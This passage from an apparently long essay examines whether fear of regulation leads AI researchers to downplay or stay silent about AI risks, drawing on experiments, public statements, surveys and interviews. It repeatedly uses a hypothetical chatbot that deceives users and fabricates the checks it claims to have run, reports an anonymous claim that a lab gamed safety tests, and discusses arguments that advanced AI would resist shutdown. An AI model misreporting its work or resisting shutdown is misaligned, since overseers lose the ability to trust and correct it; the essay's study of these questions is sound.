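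Conservatives forecast more deaths after the market video than after the government one, but only for the case in which people followed the guidelines. When the researchers compared participants by their support for free markets instead of their ideology, the effect appeared only in the other case. The effect therefore appeared in two of four tests, which gives the theory some support but does not clearly confirm it. Liberals' forecasts did not change significantly. Liberals were less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines after the market video, but that is an opinion about policy, which a person can hold while taking the virus very seriously.

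This experiment also lacked a group that wasn't told about any remedy. Its participants were volunteers from an online panel. It took place a few weeks before a presidential election in which the pandemic was a major issue, so the effect might be weaker at a calmer time.

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports surveys in which Americans who believed more strongly in climate change also gave more support to a cap-and-trade scheme or a carbon tax. Each additional point of belief was associated with 0.69 points more support among Republicans and 0.50 among Democrats. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about climate change could weaken support for the policy, or dislike of the policy could produce the doubt. They also report national surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which most Republicans believed in climate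 change, though less strongly than Democrats did. So most of a party's supporters may accept that a problem exists even when the party has opposed the usual remedies for years.

### When the speaker names a remedy

A practitioner who worries about reputation needs to know what listeners will think of the speaker, separately from whether they believe the warning. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this on 2,453 American adults, using the same fictional scientist, Dr Wilson, as Vraga and colleagues. Some participants read only a warning. Others read the warning followed by a call for either a mild law or a contentious one. For flu, the mild law would put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the contentious one would require all Americans to get a flu shot every year.

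The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the warning alone.

| Topic | Mild law | Contentious law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

The loss on flu was statistically significant, as were both gains on severe weather and the gain from the mild climate law. A contentious law therefore hurt Wilson on only one of the four topics. Participants also saw the biggest difference in controversy between the two laws on flu, so a remedy may have to be quite divisive before it hurts its proposer. These are averages, though, so the contentious climate law could have pleased one party and annoyed the other about equally and still produced a figure close to zero. The questionnaire was also flawed, because each credibility rating had eight buttons but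 labels only from 1 to 7.

A warning may not sound neutral even if it proposes no remedy. Across all the versions, of six listed motives, participants agreed most strongly that Wilson wanted to persuade people to take action, with an average of 5.57 on a seven-point scale. Agreement that his political views motivated him averaged 4.02, almost exactly the midpoint. Beall and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings.

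If listeners assume that a speaker wants something done, the engineer might do better to name the remedy. Colleagues who hear "A few weeks of retraining would fix this" have less reason to guess that the engineer wants a law. The results for mild laws are somewhat encouraging, since these laws raised credibility on two topics and did not significantly lower it on any. Nobody has tried the same comparison inside an AI company.

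### AI risks and their remedies

Campbell and Kay's climate change experiment seems to have no published equivalent for AI as of 2026. Such an experiment would need to describe the same AI risk to everyone, vary the proposed remedy and measure belief in the risk.

The nearest experiment tested how messages about AI's effects change support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's environmental effects as positive or negative to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. This weakly supports an engineer's fear that bad news about AI will help to pass a law. The experiment did not test the opposite direction, whether disliking regulation changes what people believe about AI's harms.

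Some focus groups in the summer of 2026 were closer to the subject but had a weaker design. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The scripts began with present problems such as harm to children, then covered possible catastrophes, and ended with proposed rules, including government testing and mandatory incident reports. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies made catastrophe fairly plausible to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the breach at Hugging Face, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

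By the end, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, and they preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". The word "regulation" may therefore put people off more than the measures it covers. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they objected to one remedy and not to the idea that AI is dangerous. However, the groups are poor evidence about solution aversion itself. Every participant heard the proposed remedies after the risks, and Engagious was looking for persuasive messages and changed other parts of the script between rounds.

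Solution aversion requires a remedy that people dislike, but most Americans say they want more regulation of AI. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

Party differences over AI don't follow the climate pattern either. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that since 2021 Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025, as the share of concerned Republicans fell by 9 percentage points and the share of concerned Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. If a general dislike of regulation made people dismiss AI's dangers, Republicans should have been the less worried party from the start. One possible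 explanation is that people fear a remedy less when their own side would be in charge of it. Pew also found that in 2025 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively.

None of this rules out strong solution aversion among practitioners. An engineer who dislikes regulation may be in a national minority but work mostly with people who share that dislike.

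### Telling denial from silence

The participants in these experiments also differed from AI engineers in what they knew and what they had to lose. Technical knowledge might protect against solution aversion, because someone who has read the chatbot's logs would find it harder to doubt that it invented its checks. The same knowledge might also help that person think of reasons why the invented checks don't matter. Someone whose salary depends on releasing the chatbot would have a motive to look for such reasons, even if they had no views on regulation.

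The experiments measured what people said they believed, but a person who privately accepts a danger can still keep quiet about it. The best evidence on that choice comes from *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited*, which found a correlation of 0.10 between feeling that others support one's opinion and speaking up. If half of a group felt supported and half of the whole group spoke up, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of the rest. For personal issues discussed with family, friends or neighbours, the correlation was 0.34, which would make the figures 67% and 33%.

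The relationship was no weaker online than offline, and it did not vary with the number of listeners, their opinions or the design of the study, so the small average is less likely to come from mixing very different situations. But the studies concern political opinions, and people may find it easier to report that a chatbot invented its checks than to defend an unpopular party.

An experiment could separate denial from silence among practitioners. Researchers would give AI engineers the same evidence about a deceptive chatbot and randomly vary the proposed remedy: none, retraining, a duty to report, or a licence. Each engineer would privately rate how serious the fault was, then say whether they would raise it at a meeting. Suppose engineers shown no remedy rated the fault 7 out of 10 on average, and 60% of them would raise it. If the average rating fell to 5 among engineers who read about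 a licence, that would be evidence of solution aversion. If it stayed at 7 but only 40% would raise the fault, self-censorship would be the better explanation. If both numbers fell, it would be harder to tell how much of the silence came from each cause, because mentioning a licence would also have changed which engineers still thought the fault was serious.

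## What AI researchers have said about speaking up

Nobody has yet run such an experiment on AI engineers, but since at least 2009 researchers have offered explanations for how much people in their field talk about AI's dangers. Some describe their own motives, and others guess at their colleagues' motives, often while arguing with them. People's accounts of their own motives can be flattering, but they are usually better evidence than an opponent's guess.

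### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gathered a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the field's long-term future. In their summary, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical that computers would one day design ever more intelligent successors or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer problems.

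This advice would be self-censorship only if the panellists privately thought the danger was greater than they said. Horvitz and Selman wrote that visions of both utopia and catastrophe frighten people, and that the public was overlooking the ordinary difficulties of putting AI to use. They didn't mention funding or regulation as a reason for the outreach, although AAAI had asked the panel to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

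The panel was also quite open about some other dangers. It recommended preparing for criminals and hostile governments to use AI in computer viruses, although the chairs knew of no case of this happening. It also supported more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems.

David McAllester, who chaired the discussion of long-term control, did not fully share the summary's confidence. McAllester later confirmed by email that many people had supported the wording, but personally thought that an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades should not be dismissed. By this McAllester meant a computer repeatedly improving itself, which McAllester was trying hard to achieve. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander, 2015) collects other remarks in which McAllester called such a future incredibly dangerous and thought it prudent to work on making AI friendly. Horvitz told the American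 broadcaster NPR of having "mixed feelings", and said that even a small chance of these scenarios justified some time and effort.

A co-chair and the head of a subgroup both sounded more worried when speaking for themselves than the panel did as a whole. Neither had kept quiet, but a joint report has to use wording that most members can accept, which can hide a disagreement they discuss freely elsewhere.

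### Hype, funding and private worry

In a 2013 post, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, complained about hype rather than talk of AI's dangers. Gary Marcus quoted the post in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), a New Yorker essay about excited press coverage of a new computer chip. According to LeCun, AI had "died" about four times in five decades because of hype, as people made wild claims, often to impress investors. He wanted people to be more careful because he believed disappointed expectations destroy the field, and his reason did not involve government rules.

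LeCun's post criticised boasting, so it gives an engineer no reason to withhold a report that a chatbot makes up the checks it claims to have run. Others soon applied his argument to warnings as well. A Slate article that Alexander quotes used the post to criticise Elon Musk for talking about AI as a demon, arguing that expectations fed by science fiction lead to budget cuts when AI fails to meet them.

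Russell, meanwhile, was trying to interest other academics in the risks of advanced AI. He reported that senior people who had never shown any public concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". This is the gap between private and public opinion that Kuran's theory requires. But Russell did not say who these people were, how many there were, or why they had said nothing. Some may have been afraid to speak, while others may have started worrying only recently or never been asked.

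Alexander thought that sceptics and believers in AI risk were closer than press coverage suggested. In articles about sceptics, he kept reading that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He wrote that he and the leaders of the movement concerned about AI risk agreed with both points. In his account, both sides wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, without panic or bans. Even LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, favoured precautionary measures and ethics panels like those that biologists set up in the 1970s. Krakovna (2015) concluded in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that researchers agreed that hype was bad and research into risks was good.

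If Alexander was right, sceptics were spending part of their effort arguing against restrictions that the leading believers were not calling for. Such a misreading would help explain why a researcher with modest concerns might not want to speak up.

The demand for regulation was partly real, though. Alexander sympathised with the worried side and chose the quotations, and one of the researchers on his list, Richard Sutton, had called for "social, legal, political, cultural" mechanisms to ensure a good outcome. Musk, far more famous than anyone on the list, had suggested in 2014 that AI might need regulatory oversight. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published Krakovna's article, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A sceptic in 2015 who suspected that modest requests would grow was therefore partly right. Alexander also acknowledged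 that the two sides disagreed about urgency. Some of those worried about AI thought it might improve so suddenly that nobody could prepare once it had started, and he saw little sign that most researchers had considered this.

The most direct attempt to discourage somebody from speaking up came from senior researchers who feared that Yampolskiy and Federico Pistono's paper on malevolent AI would harm the field's development and funding. Yampolskiy thought the paper made the case for worrying about AI almost undeniable. Better engineering does not stop somebody who wants to cause harm, even if a sceptic can argue that engineers will prevent any particular accident.

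Yampolskiy received the researchers' messages himself, so his account is better evidence that they were sent than of why. He does not name the senders, say how many there were or quote them. "Development" might include regulation, but the only specific worry he mentions is funding. The 2009 panel had discussed malicious uses of AI without any apparent trouble. One difference is that Yampolskiy and Pistono put "How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" in their title, which could have made a colleague worry that the paper might inspire misuse.

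### The AI100 report

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) connected public alarm with regulation much more clearly. It came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term Stanford University project that periodically asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The 17 members of the first panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and wrote that the superhuman robots of the movies were not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

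The panel also thought that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", it would make mistakes that slowed AI's development or drove it underground, which would hinder work on making AI safe and reliable. It called pressure for tougher regulation "inevitable" and said that misunderstanding "against a background of scare-mongering" could turn people against technologies that might benefit everyone. It said that regulation that stifled innovation or moved it to other countries would also be counterproductive.

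This is close to the argument for keeping quiet. In the earlier comparison of whether to speak, C stood for the harm from early regulation, which an opponent might think of mostly as lost products and competition. The AI100 panel would add lost safety research to C, so someone who cares only about safety could accept the panel's theory and hesitate to raise an alarm.

But the panel neither asked anyone to stay silent nor opposed all regulation. Its members thought regulating "AI" in general would be misguided, because the term had no clear definition and a self-driving car poses different risks from a lending program. They expected various industries to need their own rules, and they wanted governments to hire people who understood the technology.

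They also preferred some kinds of rule to others, citing a study of privacy regulation. It found that strict, detailed rules in countries such as Spain and France led companies to concentrate on avoiding punishment. Companies took more responsibility for privacy in the United States and Germany, which had set vaguer goals but combined them with tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement. An engineer who shared this view could dislike a licensing scheme but welcome a duty to publish faults.

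Fear of existing laws can also keep people quiet. The panel pointed out that American laws on computer misuse and copyright left it unclear whether outside researchers could take apart a company's AI system to test it. Researchers who feared prosecution might never look for faults, regardless of their views on new regulation. The panel wanted governments to remove such obstacles.

The panel wrote frankly about biased systems, surveillance, lost jobs and the first death in a self-driving Tesla, all of which might lead to narrow rules. But it dismissed superintelligence, the danger most likely to lead to a general law, in a few sentences. This emphasis could reflect fear of general regulation, or a sincere belief that the first set of problems was real and superintelligence was science fiction. It is impossible to tell which from the text.

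The AI100 report also does not independently confirm the 2009 panel's findings, because AI100 grew out of the earlier project and involved some of the same people. Horvitz sat on AI100's standing committee, and Barbara Grosz, a member of the 2009 panel, chaired it. Oren Etzioni served on both panels.

### Tribalism and lost benefits

The claim about superhuman robots astonished Russell. To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and the panel offered no argument for it. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He attributed the claim to "tribalism", an instinct to unite against perceived attacks on AI. He found it strange that anyone would defend AI by insisting that the field would never achieve its goals.

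Russell was guessing at other people's motives, and he had been arguing with some of them for years. The sentence he criticized could also be careless writing. It compares reality with films, in a document about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and the members may not have meant to rule out every possible intelligent machine. Even if Russell was right, tribalism is different from fear of regulation, because a researcher who feels insulted on behalf of the field will be just as defensive when no lawmaker is listening.

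Russell's other examples were Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg, who both replied to warnings by pointing to the benefits people might lose. Etzioni had also published a survey asking AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Just over two thirds chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni took to mean that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected to the survey in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had spoken publicly about the danger for years, but he had given the same answer himself and was surprised to be counted among the unworried.

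Etzioni's reply gives some idea of his motives. He wanted claims about risk to rest on data, and he was concerned that the media had misrepresented the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* started much of the argument. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He didn't mention regulation there, but a year later he proposed some in The New York Times, including a rule that an AI system must disclose that it is not human.

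Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence that the fear of regulation affected the debate. He made it in July 2017, shortly after Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Zuckerberg was criticising people who wanted to slow AI down, and Musk did want that, so Zuckerberg had not misunderstood him. But an engineer who had only a faulty chatbot to report could reasonably have concluded from the exchange that people would treat any warning as an argument against safer cars.

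A less prominent practitioner, who worked on applications of deep learning, also expressed this idea in an online discussion in about 2019, writing that AI professionals seemed to be managing the hype cycle carefully. The practitioner argued that people who know little about AI tend to see it as either perfect or terrible, and that the mood had recently moved from wanting AI everywhere to wanting governments to nationalise or ban it. Of the people cited here, this practitioner comes about as close as any to giving fear of government action as a reason for guarded speech. However, this is a single comment, and mostly an impression of how other professionals behaved.

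### Hinton, Bengio and a colleague's view of them

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google that May, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider how this would affect the company. He added that Google had behaved very responsibly. He had also changed his mind about the danger, because he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

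Hinton's account is valuable because he was describing his own restraint. While he worked for Google, its interests gave him a reason to hold back. Those interests could have included avoiding regulation, but Google also had customers, investors and a reputation to consider, and Hinton did not single out any of these concerns.

Bengio was a university professor and had no such employer to protect. In an essay that August, he wrote that for most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research because the results seemed far from human abilities. He now considered this short-sighted. By his own account, then, he had not been hiding a worry, and once he had one, he spoke about it freely. He told the journalist Stephen Witt in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping and was afraid an AI would design a pathogen to eliminate humanity, as Witt (2025) recalled in *The A.I. Prompt That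 Could End the World*.

Both men came to favour government rules for AI, so they had little to lose if listeners took them for supporters of regulation. Their stories are therefore weak evidence on whether fear of regulation keeps practitioners from raising safety concerns.

David Krueger, who had been raising the issue with colleagues for a decade, recalls in his 2026 memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the risk when journalists asked about it in the years after 2012. Deep learning had long been the underdog and was finally succeeding, and Krueger suspects that wondering whether success was a bad thing would have spoiled the moment. This is compatible with what Hinton and Bengio wrote about themselves, since people may sincerely believe a danger is decades away and also have a pleasant reason not to check. Krueger credits Bengio with soon accepting that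 the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it.

Krueger (2023) offered a more general explanation in *Facing AI extinction*, an article for New Scientist. He wrote that after several waves of hype came to nothing, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question, he argued, researchers were too quick to dismiss it as ignorance and science fiction. He first assumed they had good reasons for their lack of concern, but after ten years he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical".

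Krueger's evidence is strongest where he describes his own experience. At first, colleagues openly mocked him. By about 2016 they were polite, which was almost more puzzling. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and start describing work on computer vision. He felt that people were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs it was kindest not to discuss.

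No listener in these conversations asked whether Krueger wanted a new law. They seem to have taken a warning about extinction as a sign of eccentricity rather than a political demand. If that reaction was typical, a researcher who kept quiet about extinction in 2016 was probably more afraid of looking foolish than of helping to pass a bill.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 politicians were debating AI laws, so practitioners had much more reason to think about how politicians might use their words. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote an essay about AI's dangers that some critics treated as an attempt to win favourable regulation.

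Clark's colleague Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a political reason for careful speech. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought it was clear even then that this would cause a backlash and leave the issue polarised and stuck.

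This engineer worries that a warning will lead to regulation, while Amodei thinks exaggerated warnings made sensible action less likely. Both have a reason to choose mild words, so a researcher's cautious language is poor evidence that they oppose regulation. Someone who wants a law may tone down a warning to help it pass. Amodei was mainly criticising how other people had spoken, and he did so in a long essay about AI's dangers.

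Opponents of broad AI rules can be just as outspoken about AI's dangers as supporters. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, reviews ways that AI could lead to disaster, including people using it to cause a national or global catastrophe. Before the review, the essay objects to measures that would reduce competition between AI companies or limit advanced AI to a chosen few. It accepts restrictions for specific, measurable risks but rejects broad ones "motivated by hypothetical risks". Loury doubted that disclaimers of this kind work, but stating the objection in detail at least makes it harder to mistake the writer for a campaigner for regulation.

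Other people building AI were still more guarded in public than in private, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026), whose reporters said they were putting the private views bluntly. But industry leaders had spoken publicly about at least one danger the month before. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined senior executives from Microsoft and Meta in an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards.

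A warning that offers no remedy can also annoy people. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about it. An engineer who leaves out the remedy to avoid sounding political might get the same response. Two days after Forlini's article, Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about…* that other researchers thought the leading companies were too focused on racing each other while safety fell behind.

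Some employees would talk only through reporters. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relayed a November Axios story based on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. Legislators can quote a story even if its sources are anonymous, so people who mainly feared regulation had a good reason not to take part. The sources were probably more worried about their jobs or reputations, if they were worried about speaking at all. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a study in which reputation was also the motive for silence.

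### What the witnesses can and cannot establish

The table lists the accounts that give a reason for playing down AI's dangers or for speaking about AI with care.

| Date | Witness | Whose motives | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AAAI panel | Its own | Frightening visions, neglect of nearer problems |
| 2013 | LeCun | His own | Collapse of the field after hype |
| About 2016 | Senior researchers, as Yampolskiy recalls | Their own, second-hand | The field's development and funding |
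| 2016 | AI100 panel | Its own | Public opposition and harmful regulation |
| 2019 | Russell | Colleagues' | Tribalism |
| About 2019 | Deep learning practitioner | Mostly colleagues' | Calls to nationalise or ban AI |
| 2021 | Yampolskiy | Colleagues' | Safety costs, a moratorium or a ban |
| 2023 | Hinton | His own | Effect on his employer |
| 2023 and 2026 | Krueger | Colleagues' | Culture, history and enjoyment of success |
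| 2026 | Amodei | His own | Political backlash and deadlock |

Three of the ten entries in the table name regulation or a ban, and two name funding or the collapse of the field. Of those three, only the AI100 panel was speaking for itself, and it was predicting how the public would react, not admitting that it had left anything out. Nobody in the table describes keeping quiet about a particular danger because it might lead to a law. Hinton comes closest to admitting that he held back, but he gave Google as the reason.

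Fear of regulation may be more common than it appears from what researchers admit publicly. A researcher can admit to worrying about funding without much embarrassment, but admitting to having hidden a danger to prevent a law would be humiliating and would also be a strong argument for the law. Suppose that 200 researchers keep quiet to protect funding and another 200 keep quiet to prevent regulation. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second eventually explain why, the public will hear from ten people who feared for their funding and only two who feared regulation.

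Early accounts are a poor guide to what engineers fear now. Few governments were considering laws specifically about AI in 2013, so LeCun would have had little reason to worry about them, while another AI winter was a fairly realistic prospect. By 2026, the field was attracting heavy investment and legislators were paying attention to it.

The witnesses are also much more prominent than most practitioners. Hinton could give up his job at 75 with his reputation secure, and Amodei runs the company he works for. A young engineer who has a mortgage and works on a chatbot that invents its checks has more to lose from speaking and will find it harder to be heard. People who recently left the industry might be the most useful to ask, since they remember what they kept to themselves and have less to lose by admitting it.

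## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Surveys reach many practitioners less famous than Hinton or Amodei, but most of these surveys ask what researchers believe about AI, not whether they share those beliefs openly.

### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest survey of the field. They found that only 3% worried most about existential risk. To find participants, the team at University College London (UCL) collected 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, and in June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random.

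A month later, 7,595 people had started the survey and 5,318 had finished it. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but the team analysed answers from about 4.3% of the people it invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. An engineer at an AI company who never publishes would not have received an invitation, and someone nervous about discussing AI's risks could have ignored theirs.

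Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. By comparison, 28% of the British public thought the risks were greater in a 2023 survey. Given a list of possible harms, 77% of the researchers chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. These respondents are probably the most likely to face the engineer's dilemma, because they see dangers they could report and benefits they want to protect.

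The UCL team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Regulation came up in about 150 answers (4.0%), the same share as for privacy and for the control of AI systems.

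The 4% figure covers concerns about "too little, too much, or problematic AI governance". The published figures don't separate the three, so they don't show how many AI researchers fear regulation. Someone who wrote that governments were doing nothing would be in the same category as someone who dreaded a licensing law. The team's example answer complained of "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". This is quite close to what the engineer with the deceptive chatbot fears, but someone who wants a well-designed law could also have written it.

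The true share of researchers who feared regulation could also be higher than 4%. The question asked for one worry, so a researcher who feared regulation but feared fraud more would probably have written about fraud. Some answers in other categories may also reflect a fear of regulation. About 1% of answers expressed concern that progress would stall, and 5% concerned hype, including one complaint that people see AI "as an evil in and of itself". Even an exact count of researchers who feared regulation would not show how many had kept quiet because of that fear.

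### What researchers think of rules and open debate

Other answers to the UCL survey suggest that many researchers would accept limits on their own field. Only a quarter thought that AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among researchers in industry, 43% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first, compared with 47% in universities. Such a rule would be expensive for some of the industry researchers' employers. Two thirds of all respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

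Surveys have found mixed support for government action among AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's desire for more regulation. The researchers surveyed in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* were roughly neutral about passing regulation on that narrow topic, but they opposed a ban (-0.91 on the same scale). They were much more supportive of developers adopting safeguards now (0.79). Someone with these preferences has little reason to hide a fault from an employer who could fix it, but might hesitate to publicise it if a ban seemed likely to follow.

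Researchers' willingness to raise a concern may also depend on the kind of danger. Karanam points out that nearly a quarter of the worries were about how people use AI after it leaves the laboratory, which fits recent calls from techno-optimists to regulate the use of AI but not its development. A researcher who agrees with those calls could talk freely about fraudsters, but would find it more awkward to discuss a chatbot that deceives its users without being told to, because that fault arose in development and could become an argument for regulating development.

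Researchers seem to want AI's risks to be discussed. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the UCL survey, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, a majority wanted the field to prioritise safety research. A majority also thought researchers should review the harm their work might do before publishing it.

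However, it is easier to approve of a debate than to start one. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to tell the UCL team that the public worries too much about AI, so they may have more reason to think that a modest warning would feed an exaggerated fear.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. Gates paid participants and sent invitations that mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not "AI safety", so people had little chance to decline out of dislike for that subject. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, and thought the people who accepted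 tended to be friendly and to have time to talk or want the money.

Gates put two arguments to the 97 researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five researchers called this argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 16 did both. The second was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down. Fifty-five accepted it at some point, 36 never did, and 6 gave no clear answer. Those who rejected it mostly said that designers would not build systems with such goals, or that human overseers would step in.

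Someone who doubts the danger for these reasons has no concern to conceal. Many participants also seem to have thought little about the subject before. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. When Gates wrote to most of them again about five months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

Policy came up in 28 of the interviews. The most common view, held by 11 people, was that policymakers don't know enough about AI. Six said regulation was needed, and five wanted regulation that would not slow research. The counts don't show how many people raised the subject unprompted, because Gates asked only some participants about policy. A reader could find out from the 83 transcripts that participants agreed to share.

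None of the themes in the published counts connects a low opinion of policymakers with silence about safety concerns, although such an opinion gives people more reason to keep quiet. Regulation was also not among the main reasons people gave for not working on alignment. They had other interests, didn't see it as their problem, or wanted to see examples in current systems.

Gates also asked some participants how they would like to change their colleagues' views. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wished their colleagues cared more about ethics or safety. If many researchers privately wish this but believe their colleagues don't, they have the motive for silence that Noelle-Neumann described, whatever they think of regulation.

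Like LeCun's 2013 complaint, though, these interviews date from a time when researchers had less reason to think their statements could influence legislation.

### Accusations of self-censorship on a podcast

The six speakers in *Why They Disagree* who accused researchers and institutions of motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial were all guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he interviews well-known people for two or three hours. Truong, Puranam and Koçak used three AI models to extract the guests' arguments from 463 episodes, nearly all of those available in April 2025. This gave them 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk.

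The guests' six accusations show that the idea was circulating, but they are weak evidence of how often self-censorship happens. Famous people who agree to a three-hour public interview are among the least likely in the field to be keeping quiet, and these guests were describing other people.

The method can also miss concerns that speakers hide. The AI models filled in premises that speakers had left unstated, and about 96% of the arguments contained at least one, but these were premises the argument needed to make sense, such as that human extinction would be bad. A guest who secretly feared a disaster but argued consistently that one was unlikely would count as an optimist. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require the opinions to be sincere.

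### Interviews with company staff

Employees of the leading AI companies often have the most to report. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes interviews by Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department commissioned to assess the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and quoted some of their concerns without naming the speakers or their employers.

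One person said their laboratory was lax about safety to avoid slowing down. Another thought their laboratory could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. A third, whom Gladstone described as an expert with direct knowledge of one laboratory, believed the laboratory was gaming its safety tests.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people had not gone public because they expected they would probably lose their influence over important later decisions. This differs from fear of regulation, but it isn't purely selfish. An employee who hopes to prevent a disaster next year may reasonably stay quiet about a smaller problem now, but risks never speaking up, because there may always be a more important decision ahead.

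Harris did not say how many people had each motive. Gladstone was also advising the government on how to respond, so its interviews probably missed most people whose main fear was regulation. The same is probably true of the anonymous sources for the Axios story.

In the 2026 study that Mousicos reported, the workers' motive was worry about reputation. That worry could still involve regulation if they feared looking like campaigners for it.

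Informal conversations can reveal motives that few people would think to ask about in a questionnaire. Qureshi introduces an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who attends Silicon Valley AI parties and conferences and talks to people off the record. Sun described a man who thought that superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than humans do. She doubted that this belief was common in AI labs, but said it hindered both policy and conversations about safety.

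### A study that would ask directly

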